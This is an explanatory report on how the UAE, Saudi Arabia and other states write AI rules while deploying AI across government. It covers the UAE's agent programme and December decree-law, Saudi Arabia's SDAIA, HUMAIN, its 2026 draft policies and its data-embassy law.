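# States that write AI rules while deploying AI nationwide: the Gulf, Singapore, India, Brazil and others

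## What it means to regulate and deploy AI at the same time

Governments have to decide how to control artificial intelligence (AI) and how much of it to use themselves. Some make both decisions in the same years, often through the same ministries. Concurrent building means writing rules for AI while deploying it at national scale. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Singapore, India, Brazil, Vietnam and Kazakhstan are all doing this in some form. None of them is home to a company that makes the world's most capable models, so each also has to deal with the foreign firms that do. It is an open question whether concurrent building gives these countries different safety institutions from Europe's, and whether they have much influence over how the world handles the most capable models.

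### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, make them. Training them takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, and a few regions hold most of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 85 state-backed AI supercomputers in China as of 2025, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, 41 in North America, 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 3 in the Middle East and North Africa, and 2 in South Asia. The count leaves out private and planned clusters, so it misses much of what is under construction in the Gulf. Sovereign AI usually means models, data and compute that a state owns or controls.

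Deployment means putting a system into real use. A tax office that lets a chatbot answer taxpayers' questions has deployed AI, even if it did not develop the chatbot. An office also deploys AI when it uses an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools and little human input at each step.

Soft law consists of guidelines, frameworks and codes that carry no legal penalty, such as the UAE's Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence. A risk-based law, such as the European Union's AI Act, carries penalties, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous classes. A regulatory sandbox lets chosen firms test products under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. Britain's financial regulator opened a widely copied one in 2016. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests models and studies their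 risks. Britain's, founded in 2023, examines models from the leading companies, sometimes before release, but cannot block their release.

### How late are the "late adopters"?

"Late-adopting" describes these states fairly well in two respects. They came late to frontier development, and most still have no binding AI law, except Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Having no such law is common, though. In December 2025, Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation, found that only three of the 14 jurisdictions it surveyed had comprehensive AI legislation. The other 11, including the United States and Britain, had only voluntary frameworks, sector rules or bills still under debate.

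The label does not fit two of the seven at all when judged by everyday use. Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, which produces text, images or code on request. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reported the newest figures, for the second quarter of 2026. The earlier columns below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

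| Share of working-age people using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The United States, which leads in frontier models, ranked 21st in the first quarter at 31.3%, less than half the Emirati rate. The other five states ranked lower. Saudi Arabia climbed from 30th to 25th in the second quarter, and India, Brazil, Vietnam and Kazakhstan were outside the top 25 in the first. User shares in Kazakhstan and Vietnam are growing quickly, however, rising by about a quarter between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, according to Microsoft.

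These are rather indirect estimates. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, scale up anonymised usage records from Microsoft's own software to account for devices and phones that Microsoft cannot see, across 147 economies. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of thin coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China, none of them among the seven. Someone who tried a chatbot once in the quarter counts the same as someone who uses it all day. A second source also suggests high adoption in the UAE. Ata, in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, reported in August 2026 that the World Bank had placed the country in that group. The Bank also praised the Falcon models, which the UAE trained itself, so even "late in development" needs some care there, although Falcon is not at the frontier.

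The bigger limit is that the figures count people who use chatbots. They don't cover the AI systems ministries have installed, which matter most when a state regulates and deploys AI at the same time.

### Rules first, or both together

The European Union originally planned to set rules for AI systems before deploying them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the EU adopted it in 2024, and its requirements were to take effect in stages over the following years.

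The EU's AI Act has four tiers. The first bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The second covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide on credit or work inside medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the requirements before they sell it. The third carries only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else is largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and requires extra testing and incident reporting for the most powerful, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. National authorities can order an unsafe system off the market, the Commission supervises the general-purpose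 models, and fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the general-purpose duties that August. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them.

Other legislatures have treated this design as a template or a warning. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) lists Brazil, Peru and Chile among countries whose bills take a similar approach, and notes that Antigua and Barbuda was studying the Act with a view to similar rules. The institute, which advises governments in more than 45 countries and favours light regulation, thinks copying the Act outright is a mistake. One reason it gives is that countries that make AI want different things from the rules than countries that get it from others.

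Suppose a health ministry wants software that reads X-rays. If rules come first, a law already classes such software as high-risk, the vendor documents and tests it, and an outside body can refuse it before hospitals buy it. If the ministry regulates and deploys at the same time, it signs the contract and hospitals start using the software while a nearby office drafts the guidance, perhaps revising it when radiologists complain. The ministry then learns from its own patients, but it has spent its budget and made a public promise before anyone has settled what would count as failure.

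No state follows either sequence cleanly. European employers were using hiring software long before 2024. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, written before anyone knew what the most important systems would be, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one after ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 made the gap obvious.

### What theory predicts

That gap is an example of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology, and these two conditions seldom hold together. Early on, change is easy but nobody can foresee what will go wrong. By the time the harm is clear, too much depends on the technology for it to be changed easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes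 the late difficulty to the groups that have grown up around a technology and have an interest in its survival. Collingridge's remedy was corrigibility, which means preferring choices that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling revisit the argument in light of newer concerns about accountability and public participation, which bear directly on states where the government is itself the customer.

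Deploying AI while writing the rules for it can both ease and worsen Collingridge's dilemma. A state that runs its own systems sees their failures early, while the rules are still in draft, so for a time it could both understand the problems and be able to fix them. But national deployment also shortens that time, as officials retrain, vendors integrate their software, old procedures lapse, and the government itself gains an interest in continuing. Collingridge's argument suggests good results where contracts allow the state to exit and the old procedure still works, and entrenchment where a leader has announced a target and a date. One sign of a good result would be a government withdrawing its own system after finding a fault in it.

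The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron took a more hopeful view in his 1952 essay "Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective", which explained why Germany and then Russia industrialised so fast once they started. Latecomers could begin with the newest machinery, borrowing what earlier countries had paid to invent. They lacked things that Britain had built up slowly, such as private capital, so Germany relied on large investment banks and Russia on the state. Countries that were further behind used more centralised substitutes.

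Applied to AI, Gerschenkron's argument predicts that latecomers will skip stages by adopting the best current models and borrowing rules and tests that have already worked elsewhere. It also predicts that their institutions will differ from the pioneers', with one strong central body doing work that is split among many in Europe. Gerschenkron wrote about factories, not regulators, so the second prediction is an analogy. The first is also weaker for AI, because a Russian ironworks owned its imported furnace, while a ministry that rents a frontier model over the internet depends on a developer who can change the model, raise the price or cut off access.

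The usage data don't show an automatic advantage for latecomers either. The gap in use between the Global North and the Global South grew from 10.6 percentage points in the second half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft, as reported by RYT9, attributed this to poor access to electricity, internet connections and digital skills. Misra and colleagues found that use rises strongly with national income. The UAE and Singapore probably lead because they are rich and well connected, so they are weak evidence that starting late helps.

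The most pessimistic prediction comes from development studies. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) asked why decades of aid had done so little to improve many states' ability to get things done. One of their answers is isomorphic mimicry, a term borrowed from biology, where a harmless snake gains protection by resembling a venomous one. A government adopts the "outward forms" of institutions that work elsewhere, which hides the fact that its own do not work. The other is premature load bearing, in which reformers place unrealistic demands on a new organisation, it fails, and people lose faith in the reform. Devpolicy Blog's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011) drew a further point from an earlier paper by the same three, that the quality of government very rarely improves quickly.

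On this view, building regulators while deploying AI is likely to produce AI authorities, ethics boards and safety institutes with familiar names and few engineers. A new authority that must license, audit, run a sandbox and attract investors in its first year is carrying the kind of load the three had in mind. Some evidence supports this. The Tony Blair Institute describes regulators in the Global South as short of specialists and unfamiliar with the new legal tools. Stanford HAI treats published national AI strategies as a record of intent rather than progress, because its data don't cover what governments carry out.

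Still, the theory should apply to some of the seven states more than others. Pritchett and colleagues used Singapore as their example of a highly capable state and India as a middling one. Copying a statute also doesn't by itself prove mimicry, because the state may have trained inspectors to enforce it.

### Five questions for each country

The text of a law will rarely settle which prediction holds. Five questions about practice come closer.

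1. **What has the state deployed, and who owns it?** A ministry may rent a foreign model, run an open one on its own machines or commission its own. Ownership decides who can alter the system or switch it off, and how far the state has really borrowed a technology in Gerschenkron's sense.

2. **What binds?** A country without an AI law may still have rules with teeth. In July 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer commission fined Meta $220 million for breaking local data-protection rules, as the Tony Blair Institute recounts. Conversely, an AI statute with no implementing rules may bind nobody yet.

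3. **Who tests models?** It could be the vendor, the ministry that buys, a safety institute or a foreign body whose results the state accepts. It matters whether the tester publishes and whether a bad result delays anything. An institute that has never examined a model is the plainest kind of mimicry.

4. **Who can stop a system?** This takes a legal power and a practical one. A regulator may have the authority to suspend a benefits system and still be unable to use it, if no clerk remembers how to pay benefits without the software.

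5. **Is the regulator separate from the promoter?** The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and policed it, until Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because critics thought the two jobs did not mix. The usual defence of a combined body is that expertise is scarce, and in a small state with a few dozen AI specialists that defence has some force. It has less force when the body must judge systems that it built.

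## United Arab Emirates: AI agents in half of government without an AI law

In April 2026 the UAE's Cabinet gave the federal government two years to move half of its sectors, services and operations onto AI agents. The country had no AI law, and *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, a guide by the law firm CMS, listed none as forthcoming. On 8 December the government issued a decree-law on how federal bodies may use AI. The UAE still has no general AI law for private companies.

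### The federal programme, April to December

The Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, describes agents that act on their own initiative once officials have redesigned policies and procedures around them. Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* goes further, describing systems meant to carry out decisions in real time without human intervention. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, formed a taskforce overseen by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, and chaired by Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs. The government will judge ministers and agency heads on how quickly and how well they adopt agents. The Cabinet also approved a policy of collecting data once and sharing it across agencies. Agents need this shared data to handle cases that involve more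 than one ministry.

The official descriptions leave unclear what counts as one service or operation. An agent that resets staff passwords and an agent that decides on residence permits might each count once. The government could therefore reach 50% without using agents for hard decisions, or fall short even after automating the most important ones.

Sheikh Mohammed launched the first four agents on 20 May, at a retreat in Abu Dhabi for more than 400 ministers and officials. They look fairly modest as described in Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026). The procurement agent streamlines purchasing for procurement teams, and the tax-audit agent checks data and shortens reviews. The customer service agent, officially the Customer Happiness AI Agent, finds information for staff who answer the public. The technical support agent manages IT services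 and helps engineers fix faults. Most of this helps employees, which is well short of government without human intervention. The announcement named no developers and gave no error rates.

In June, 50 federal bodies began 90-day "sprints", each choosing one service or operation to convert. According to a state news agency text in Sharjah24 (2026), the phases were exploration, design and implementation planning, so a body could finish on time with a plan but no working agent. Officials at the workshop discussed criteria for choosing what to convert first, including the number of transactions and beneficiaries, the clarity of the procedure, the readiness of the data, and the likely gains in quality, cost and satisfaction. The list did not include how badly a mistake could hurt someone. The same month, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court adopted a higher target of 75% and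 created prizes for staff who build effective agents, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

The programme then expanded from services to policy. On 9 August more than 100 officials met in Dubai to start a "strategic track", which uses AI for policy-making, foresight, performance management and other planning work under the principle "human leads, AI enables". Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) suggests that executive decision-making may well test that principle. A separate workshop covered technology, and officials were still building the data infrastructure that agents depend on, according to Al Hammadi in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*.

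On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agents and FedAI, a shared platform through which federal bodies will get models and tools. The first 17 partners, some Emirati and some foreign, joined two days later. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets: train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time that government operations take by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, and run at least 90% of agents on secure government infrastructure. The report gives no baseline for accuracy, so that target means little. If staff already get 95 of every 100 tax files right, accuracy cannot rise by 90%, though they could perhaps cut errors by 90%.

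The government also plans to offer a personal assistant called Mira to all its customers from March 2027. Mira will be a bigger test than the four agents from May because the public will use it directly.

There is little evidence yet on results. Gokulan's report covers targets and partners but gives no results from the summer sprints. The fullest usage numbers come from ADNOC, the state oil company. Its chief executive told the May retreat that the company ran over 115 agents in functions such as finance and auditing, and that employees had built 3,000 more that were in active use. These figures suggest that a large Emirati organisation can get its staff to use agents, but they don't measure how often the agents are right.

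### Dubai's two-year plan for private firms

In early May Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, announced that the emirate's whole private sector should move to agentic AI within two years. The Next Web's *Every government has an AI strategy* (2026) calls this a mandate with a deadline, which seems too strong. The measures it describes require the Dubai Chamber of Commerce to organise investment funds, training for business councils and incubators for start-ups, and the article mentions no penalty for firms that don't switch.

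When the plan began, the Chamber had not published the size of the funds or the rules for joining an incubator. The Next Web worried that firms might install agents to please the government, without changing how they work. A survey that Middle East AI News cited in August found 38% of UAE firms already running agents, against 32% worldwide. But the survey covers the whole country, not just Dubai, and its sponsor, Confluent, sells data software to such firms. It can serve as a rough baseline, but Dubai would need comparable figures from 2028 to claim that the plan had worked.

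### AI in law-making

The UAE is also using AI in its own rule-making. In April 2025 the Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem and created an office within the Cabinet to run it. The system centres on a map that links federal and local laws to court rulings, executive procedures and public services. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, a government white paper of January 2026 calls the finished version a "unified regulatory digital twin", which would also cover the law of the financial free zones.

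Suppose a ministry wants to license clinics faster. The system would find the relevant laws, the judgments that interpret them and the procedures that licensing staff follow. It would point out conflicts, such as two agencies demanding the same inspection, and draft an amendment within limits that human drafters set. After the change took effect, it would track measures such as waiting times, and officials could respond with guidance or another small amendment. If the system misreads one judgment, the mistake could enter every draft that relies on that judgment. A conflict the system misses is also harder for a human reviewer to catch than a badly drafted sentence.

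Much of this remains a plan. In January 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said the government was still developing the ecosystem and that authority "must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

The best-known claim about the project is that it will speed up law-making by up to 70%. This was a forecast, made in the 2025 announcement before the system existed. The Financial Times' *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* reported that researchers found the details scant and that experts doubted the technology's reliability. No published comparison of laws drafted with and without the system supports the figure. The overall saving also depends on which part of the work gets faster. If drafting takes three months of a year-long process and the rest goes on consultation and negotiation between ministries, a 70% cut in drafting time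 saves about two months, or 17% of the total. The white paper ranks "legislative coherence and clarity" above faster law, and that is a more sensible goal than a 70% speed-up.

In 2025 the government also approved a National Artificial Intelligence System as an advisory member of all government councils, according to the news site Emirates7. In September 2026 the prime minister unveiled an AI adviser for the Cabinet itself, which *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) linked to faster and more accurate decisions. The system only advises ministers, so they remain responsible. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much it influences them, because the constitution keeps Cabinet deliberations secret.

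### What binds

The UAE's 2024 AI charter is non-binding, and its twelve principles include safety, transparency and human oversight. (A January 2026 framework for AI agents that some websites attribute to the UAE is Singapore's.) Binding rules came from more general laws. The 2021 cybercrime law punishes unauthorised access and misuse of data. The federal data-protection law, also from 2021, sets duties for companies that process personal data, but it excludes government data and the government bodies that handle it. In June 2026, nearly five years after that law was adopted, Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) still treated its enforcement as an open question for businesses.

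The rules differ again inside two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM). These districts have their own commercial law, courts and data-protection commissioners, although federal criminal law still applies. The DIFC's data law has covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems since 2023. Firms must tell people when such a system processes their data, and high-risk uses need certification and a responsible officer. ADGM's 2021 regulations follow the European model and limit fully automated decisions. A bank customer in the DIFC therefore had clearer rights over automated processing than a resident dealing with a federal ministry.

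The December decree-law narrows that gap. It lets federal bodies use AI in their functions and decisions without waiting for the government to amend each statute that gives a power to a named authority. But according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026), the fullest newspaper account, a federal body must assess and classify the risks before and during use. It must keep human oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, and it may not let AI replace its own discretion. If a system plays a substantial part in preparing a decision that legally affects someone, the body must tell that person, subject to secrecy and security.

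The decree-law does not, however, cover private companies, the free zones, or systems that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions, and cannot choose a course of action or carry it out with other tools. The Cabinet will write the detailed controls later, including who supervises compliance. The official summary in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) mentions no penalty for a federal body that ignores its duties. The Cabinet has separately ordered a draft law on AI in health care, according to another Dubai Media Office report, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*.

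One candidate for supervisor is the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which the government created in 2026. Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* reports that it merges the federal AI office, the digital-government arm of the telecoms regulator and the Emirates Data Office, the body meant to enforce the data-protection law. Its chairman, AI minister Omar Sultan Al Olama, would have to both promote and police AI. The Authority also reports to the Cabinet that set the 50% target.

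### When a tax agent gets it wrong

*الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل* (2026), a column in Al Bayan, asked in October who reviews an algorithm's decision about a person and who is responsible if it is wrong. The tax-audit agent is a good test case for both questions.

Suppose an importer in Sharjah files a value added tax return. An AI agent compares it with customs records, counts a 4 million dirham shipment twice, and wrongly calculates that the importer owes another 200,000 dirhams (about $54,000). An auditor with forty other files open accepts the finding, and the Federal Tax Authority sends a demand.

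The Tax Authority is responsible for the demand. Under the decree-law, AI is an aid and using it transfers no power, so the Authority can't shift responsibility to the software. No published rule specifies which official within the Authority is responsible. The developer's liability would depend on its contract, and the government has not said who built the agent.

The importer may never learn that an agent was involved. If the agent can send requests or open an audit by itself, the decree-law covers it and the Authority must disclose its role. If it only analyses records and suggests a figure, it probably falls within the exclusion, even if all the auditor does is click "accept". The official description refers to data verification and review, which fits either case. Where the duty applies, the Authority must disclose that AI played a part, but Al Bayan's account mentions no right to see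 how the system reached its finding.

The importer can appeal under ordinary tax law. The 2022 tax procedures law gives it 40 business days to ask the Authority to reconsider. If that fails, it can object to a Tax Disputes Resolution Committee, but it must first pay the disputed tax. Because the amount exceeds 100,000 dirhams, it can then go to a federal court. The decree-law protects these rights and adds no new ones. A firm with an accountant and some cash can make real use of them, but a small shop might find it cheaper to pay than to appeal.

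The Tax Authority could presumably stop using the agent, and the Cabinet could order it to. No published rule lets an outside regulator suspend it, sets an error rate at which it must stop, or requires the Authority to recheck other importers' files for the same double counting. A court that agreed with the importer would cancel that one assessment, but the agent could make the same mistake the next day.

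### G42 and TII

Two Abu Dhabi organisations develop much of the UAE's own AI. G42, a holding company, builds models and data centres. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, makes the Falcon models. Both were among the 16 organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

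G42 published its framework on time. It covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, and ties stronger security and tighter limits on release to specific dangerous capabilities. TII's record is weaker. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, listed G42 but not TII among the twelve companies with published frameworks in its 2025 comparison. TII could argue that Falcon is not a frontier model, but that would leave it unclear what its Seoul commitment covered. TII also lets anyone download Falcon's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The licence forbids harmful uses, but TII can't recall a copy from someone who ignores it.

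The commitments came with no inspector or penalty, so outsiders can check whether a framework exists much more easily than whether a company follows it. G42's framework may also matter less than the data centres it is developing, including the Stargate UAE campus, because its own models trail the leaders and those data centres will run other companies' frontier models.

The clearest change in G42's conduct came from foreign pressure. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes how White House concern in 2023 about G42's Chinese ties led the company to divest from Chinese firms and remove Huawei equipment from its data centres. But Lunate, a separate company with the same chairman, took over G42's China fund. The chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and chairs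 the council that oversees AI in Abu Dhabi, so an Emirati regulator that challenged G42 would be challenging one of the most powerful people in the country.

### Speed and oversight

Officials argue that waiting is the greater risk. Al Olama told the May retreat that governments which adopt agents early will lead in competitiveness and that the rest will fall further behind. The National's *UAE is on a journey to see what Agentic AI can do* (2026), an editorial in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, makes the better argument that a two-year timetable gives the government a chance to see what works. The UAE has also spent about 20 years putting services online, and most residents use UAE Pass, its digital identity system. This experience makes the "premature load bearing" that worried Pritchett and colleagues less likely here than in a poorer state with a new agency and no engineers.

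Ray and colleagues, whose report Google supported, are broadly friendly to the UAE, so their criticisms carry some weight. They rate the country an "advanced" AI power, with 17.5 points out of 25, but say that moving so fast has meant less public deliberation and independent oversight. They cite the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that puts the country in "Tier 4" of its index and faults it for weak oversight and a lack of laws on algorithmic transparency. The government has more than fifty chief AI officers who are supposed to address risks, but their actual authority varies.

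Surveillance makes the lack of oversight more serious. Dubai's police have used facial recognition cameras since 2018. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials considered ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, a spying tool, though its makers denied this. Agents that draw on shared records could save residents from filling in the same form repeatedly. However, the records could also let officials build a detailed picture of one person, and the data-protection law, an obvious check, excludes government bodies. The decree-law limits an AI system's access to data to the authorised purpose, but enforcement will depend on controls that the Cabinet has not yet written.

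Deploying AI early helps a government only if it learns of its mistakes, and the UAE's incentives to report them look poor. Ministers earn credit for speed and their staff win prizes for building agents, while the impact assessments under the April framework stay inside government. A journalist who found the double-counted shipment would have to consider the cybercrime law, which also punishes false news online and which Human Rights Watch has criticised for chilling speech. The Federal National Council, the country's closest equivalent to a parliament, can question ministers but cannot block their laws.

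A centralised government could withdraw a bad agent in a day, which is one advantage it has over Europe's regulators. The Cabinet's forthcoming controls could make quick withdrawal more likely by requiring agencies to publish error rates and letting someone outside the taskforce suspend an agent. They could also extend the decree-law to systems that only "suggest", since a busy auditor's approval may be the only step between a suggestion and a tax bill.

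## Saudi Arabia: one authority that promotes, operates and regulates AI

In 2026 the UAE put AI promotion, digital government and data protection under one authority. Saudi Arabia had done much the same in 2019, when a royal order created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA). Cabinet Resolution 292, from December 2019, put SDAIA in charge of regulating, developing and overseeing data and AI across the country, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. SDAIA enforces a data-protection law with fines, but Saudi Arabia has no AI law, and SDAIA's rules on AI itself are still guidance or drafts.

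### What SDAIA runs

DGA Group's consultancy report *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) describes SDAIA's three agencies. The National Data Management Office writes the data rules, the National Information Center operates national data infrastructure, and the National Center for AI does research and puts AI into use.

InDiplomacy describes Hexagon, a 480-megawatt government data centre, and a National Data Lake that joins more than 430 government systems. A data lake stores records from separate databases together, so one query can cover data that ministries used to hold separately. Many residents know SDAIA through Tawakkalna, the app it launched in 2020 to issue movement permits during the pandemic and later turned into a general government app. SDAIA also uses a National Data Index to grade how well other public bodies manage data. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Builds Regulatory Environment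 for Data, AI to Promote Responsible Use* lists the index among SDAIA's regulatory tools.

SDAIA also wrote the national AI strategy, the *National Strategy for Data and AI* (2020), which names Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman of SDAIA's board. DGA Group lists the strategy's targets for 2030, all of which measure growth: a place among the top 15 AI nations, about $20 billion of investment, 20,000 specialists and 300 start-ups.

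### HUMAIN

The crown prince also chairs Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, and HUMAIN, the AI company it launched in May 2025. HUMAIN is meant to operate and invest in every part of the AI business, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, puts the fund's allocation to AI ventures, including HUMAIN, at more than $40 billion. HUMAIN's plans include data centres with 500 megawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, which depend on American export licences, and a cluster in which Amazon's cloud division is investing over $5 billion.

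HUMAIN also offers ALLaM, an Arabic language model that SDAIA researchers developed before the company existed, so SDAIA may have to regulate a product it built. The government is also a customer. DGA Group reports that the Ministry of Commerce has adopted a HUMAIN computing cluster.

### The 2026 policies

The Council of Ministers declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence" in March, and new documents followed quickly. By September a SDAIA adviser counted more than 12 tools for governing AI, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Of the four from this year that matter most, SDAIA issued three and the National Cybersecurity Authority, a separate body, issued the fourth.

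| Instrument | Latest known step | Whom it addresses | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Policy | Draft, still under development in September | Public bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI | It would, if adopted |
| AI-First Policy | Draft; comments closed on 28 July | Mainly government bodies | Unclear until there is a final text |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Final; launched on 14 July | All public and private organisations | No |
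| AI Cybersecurity Guidelines | Draft; comments closed on 5 August | Organisations that design, develop or deploy AI | No |

The draft Responsible AI Policy is the closest thing Saudi Arabia has to an AI law. It would sort systems by risk, require organisations to register them, and provide for audits and a regulatory sandbox. Developers would have to make systems easier to interpret, reduce bias and watermark all AI outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation on draft Responsible AI* (2026). A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise AI-made material. Taken literally, the requirement would cover even a short reply from a shop's chatbot. Watermarks work fairly well in images, but a light rewrite can remove them from text, and a Saudi firm that rents a foreign model can't build one into it.

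The OECD's entry on the draft, *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), lists it as binding but states that later regulations and compliance mechanisms are expected to make it enforceable, so adoption alone may not bring any penalties. The entry also attributes "early outcomes" to the policy, such as greater awareness of AI governance, even though the policy is still a draft. InDiplomacy reports that SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, has boasted that the Kingdom ranks third in contributions to this OECD database, with more than 60 policies. Countries rise in that ranking by publishing documents, which is close to what Pritchett and colleagues meant by adopting the outward forms of working institutions.

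The draft AI-First Policy would make AI the default option for officials to consider in public services and operations. It aims to raise productivity, improve service and lower costs, according to Akhbaar24's *توجيه الجهات الحكومية باعتماد سياسة "الذكاء الاصطناعي أولاً"* (2026). This is less demanding than the Emirati target of 50%, because an agency could consider AI and turn it down. But an official who prefers the old procedure would probably have to explain why.

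The risk framework is the only one of the four that SDAIA has finished. Gowling WLG dates it to April, but Akhbaar24 reported the launch on 14 July and described it as a guidance reference. An organisation lists the ways a system could cause harm and scores each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and for impact. Likelihood runs from "rare" (below a 1% chance per year) to "near-certain" (50% or more). Impact runs from "low" to "catastrophic", which covers threats to public safety and large leaks of sensitive data. Multiplying the two scores gives the risk level: 1–2 is low, 3–6 medium, 8–12 high and 16 catastrophic. The organisation then avoids, reduces, transfers or accepts each risk, and keeps monitoring it.

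Multiplying likelihood by severity gives strange results for the worst harms. A system with a 40% chance each year of a catastrophic failure scores 3 × 4 = 12, which is only "high". A catastrophe with a 0.9% yearly chance scores 1 × 4 = 4, the same "medium" rating as a minor nuisance that is almost certain to happen. Over ten years, that 0.9% adds up to nearly 9%, and few hospitals would consider that a medium risk.

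Organisations score themselves under the framework, which has no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. In its worked example, staff at a government agency use a language model to draft memos and reports. The model handles no sensitive data and a person reviews everything. There are eight risks in the assessment, all rated medium. A system that helps decide who gets a benefit would have been a much harder and more useful example. While the framework was in draft, the US International Trade Administration encouraged American AI companies to send comments to SDAIA.

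The fourth document, the National Cybersecurity Authority's *Draft of AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026), covers governance, defence, resilience and outside suppliers. It applies to AI agents as well as chatbots, and addresses attacks such as prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or file makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The guidelines would be advisory even in final form, but the authority's older Essential Cybersecurity Controls bind government bodies and private operators of critical infrastructure. HSF Kramer notes that some AI systems may count as such infrastructure. The strictest Saudi duties for those systems would then come from the cybersecurity authority rather than SDAIA.

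### Data embassies

In April 2025 the government put out for comment a draft Global AI Hub Law, which deals with data storage and would not supply the AI statute the country lacks. It would allow "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil where a foreign country's law governs the data. Estonia pioneered the idea with a 2017 agreement to keep copies of its state registers in Luxembourg, under protections similar to those of an embassy building.

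The Saudi draft has three types of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would keep its own data and systems for its exclusive use, under an agreement with the Kingdom. In an extended hub, a company would operate the facility under an agreement between the two states, and the foreign country's law would apply. In a virtual hub, which needs no separate site, a cloud provider in the Kingdom would host customers' data subject to the law and courts of a designated foreign state.

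If a French insurer stored its customer files in a virtual hub near Riyadh, with France as the designated state, a French court could order the provider to hand over a file, and Saudi courts would help enforce the order. A Saudi official seeking the same file would have to go through French law. Without such an arrangement, the insurer's lawyers would worry that Saudi authorities could demand the files directly, and cheap electricity wouldn't remove that worry. The law is therefore useful to a country that wants to sell computing to the world. A cautious customer would still ask whether Saudi Arabia would keep its promise in a serious dispute over its national security.

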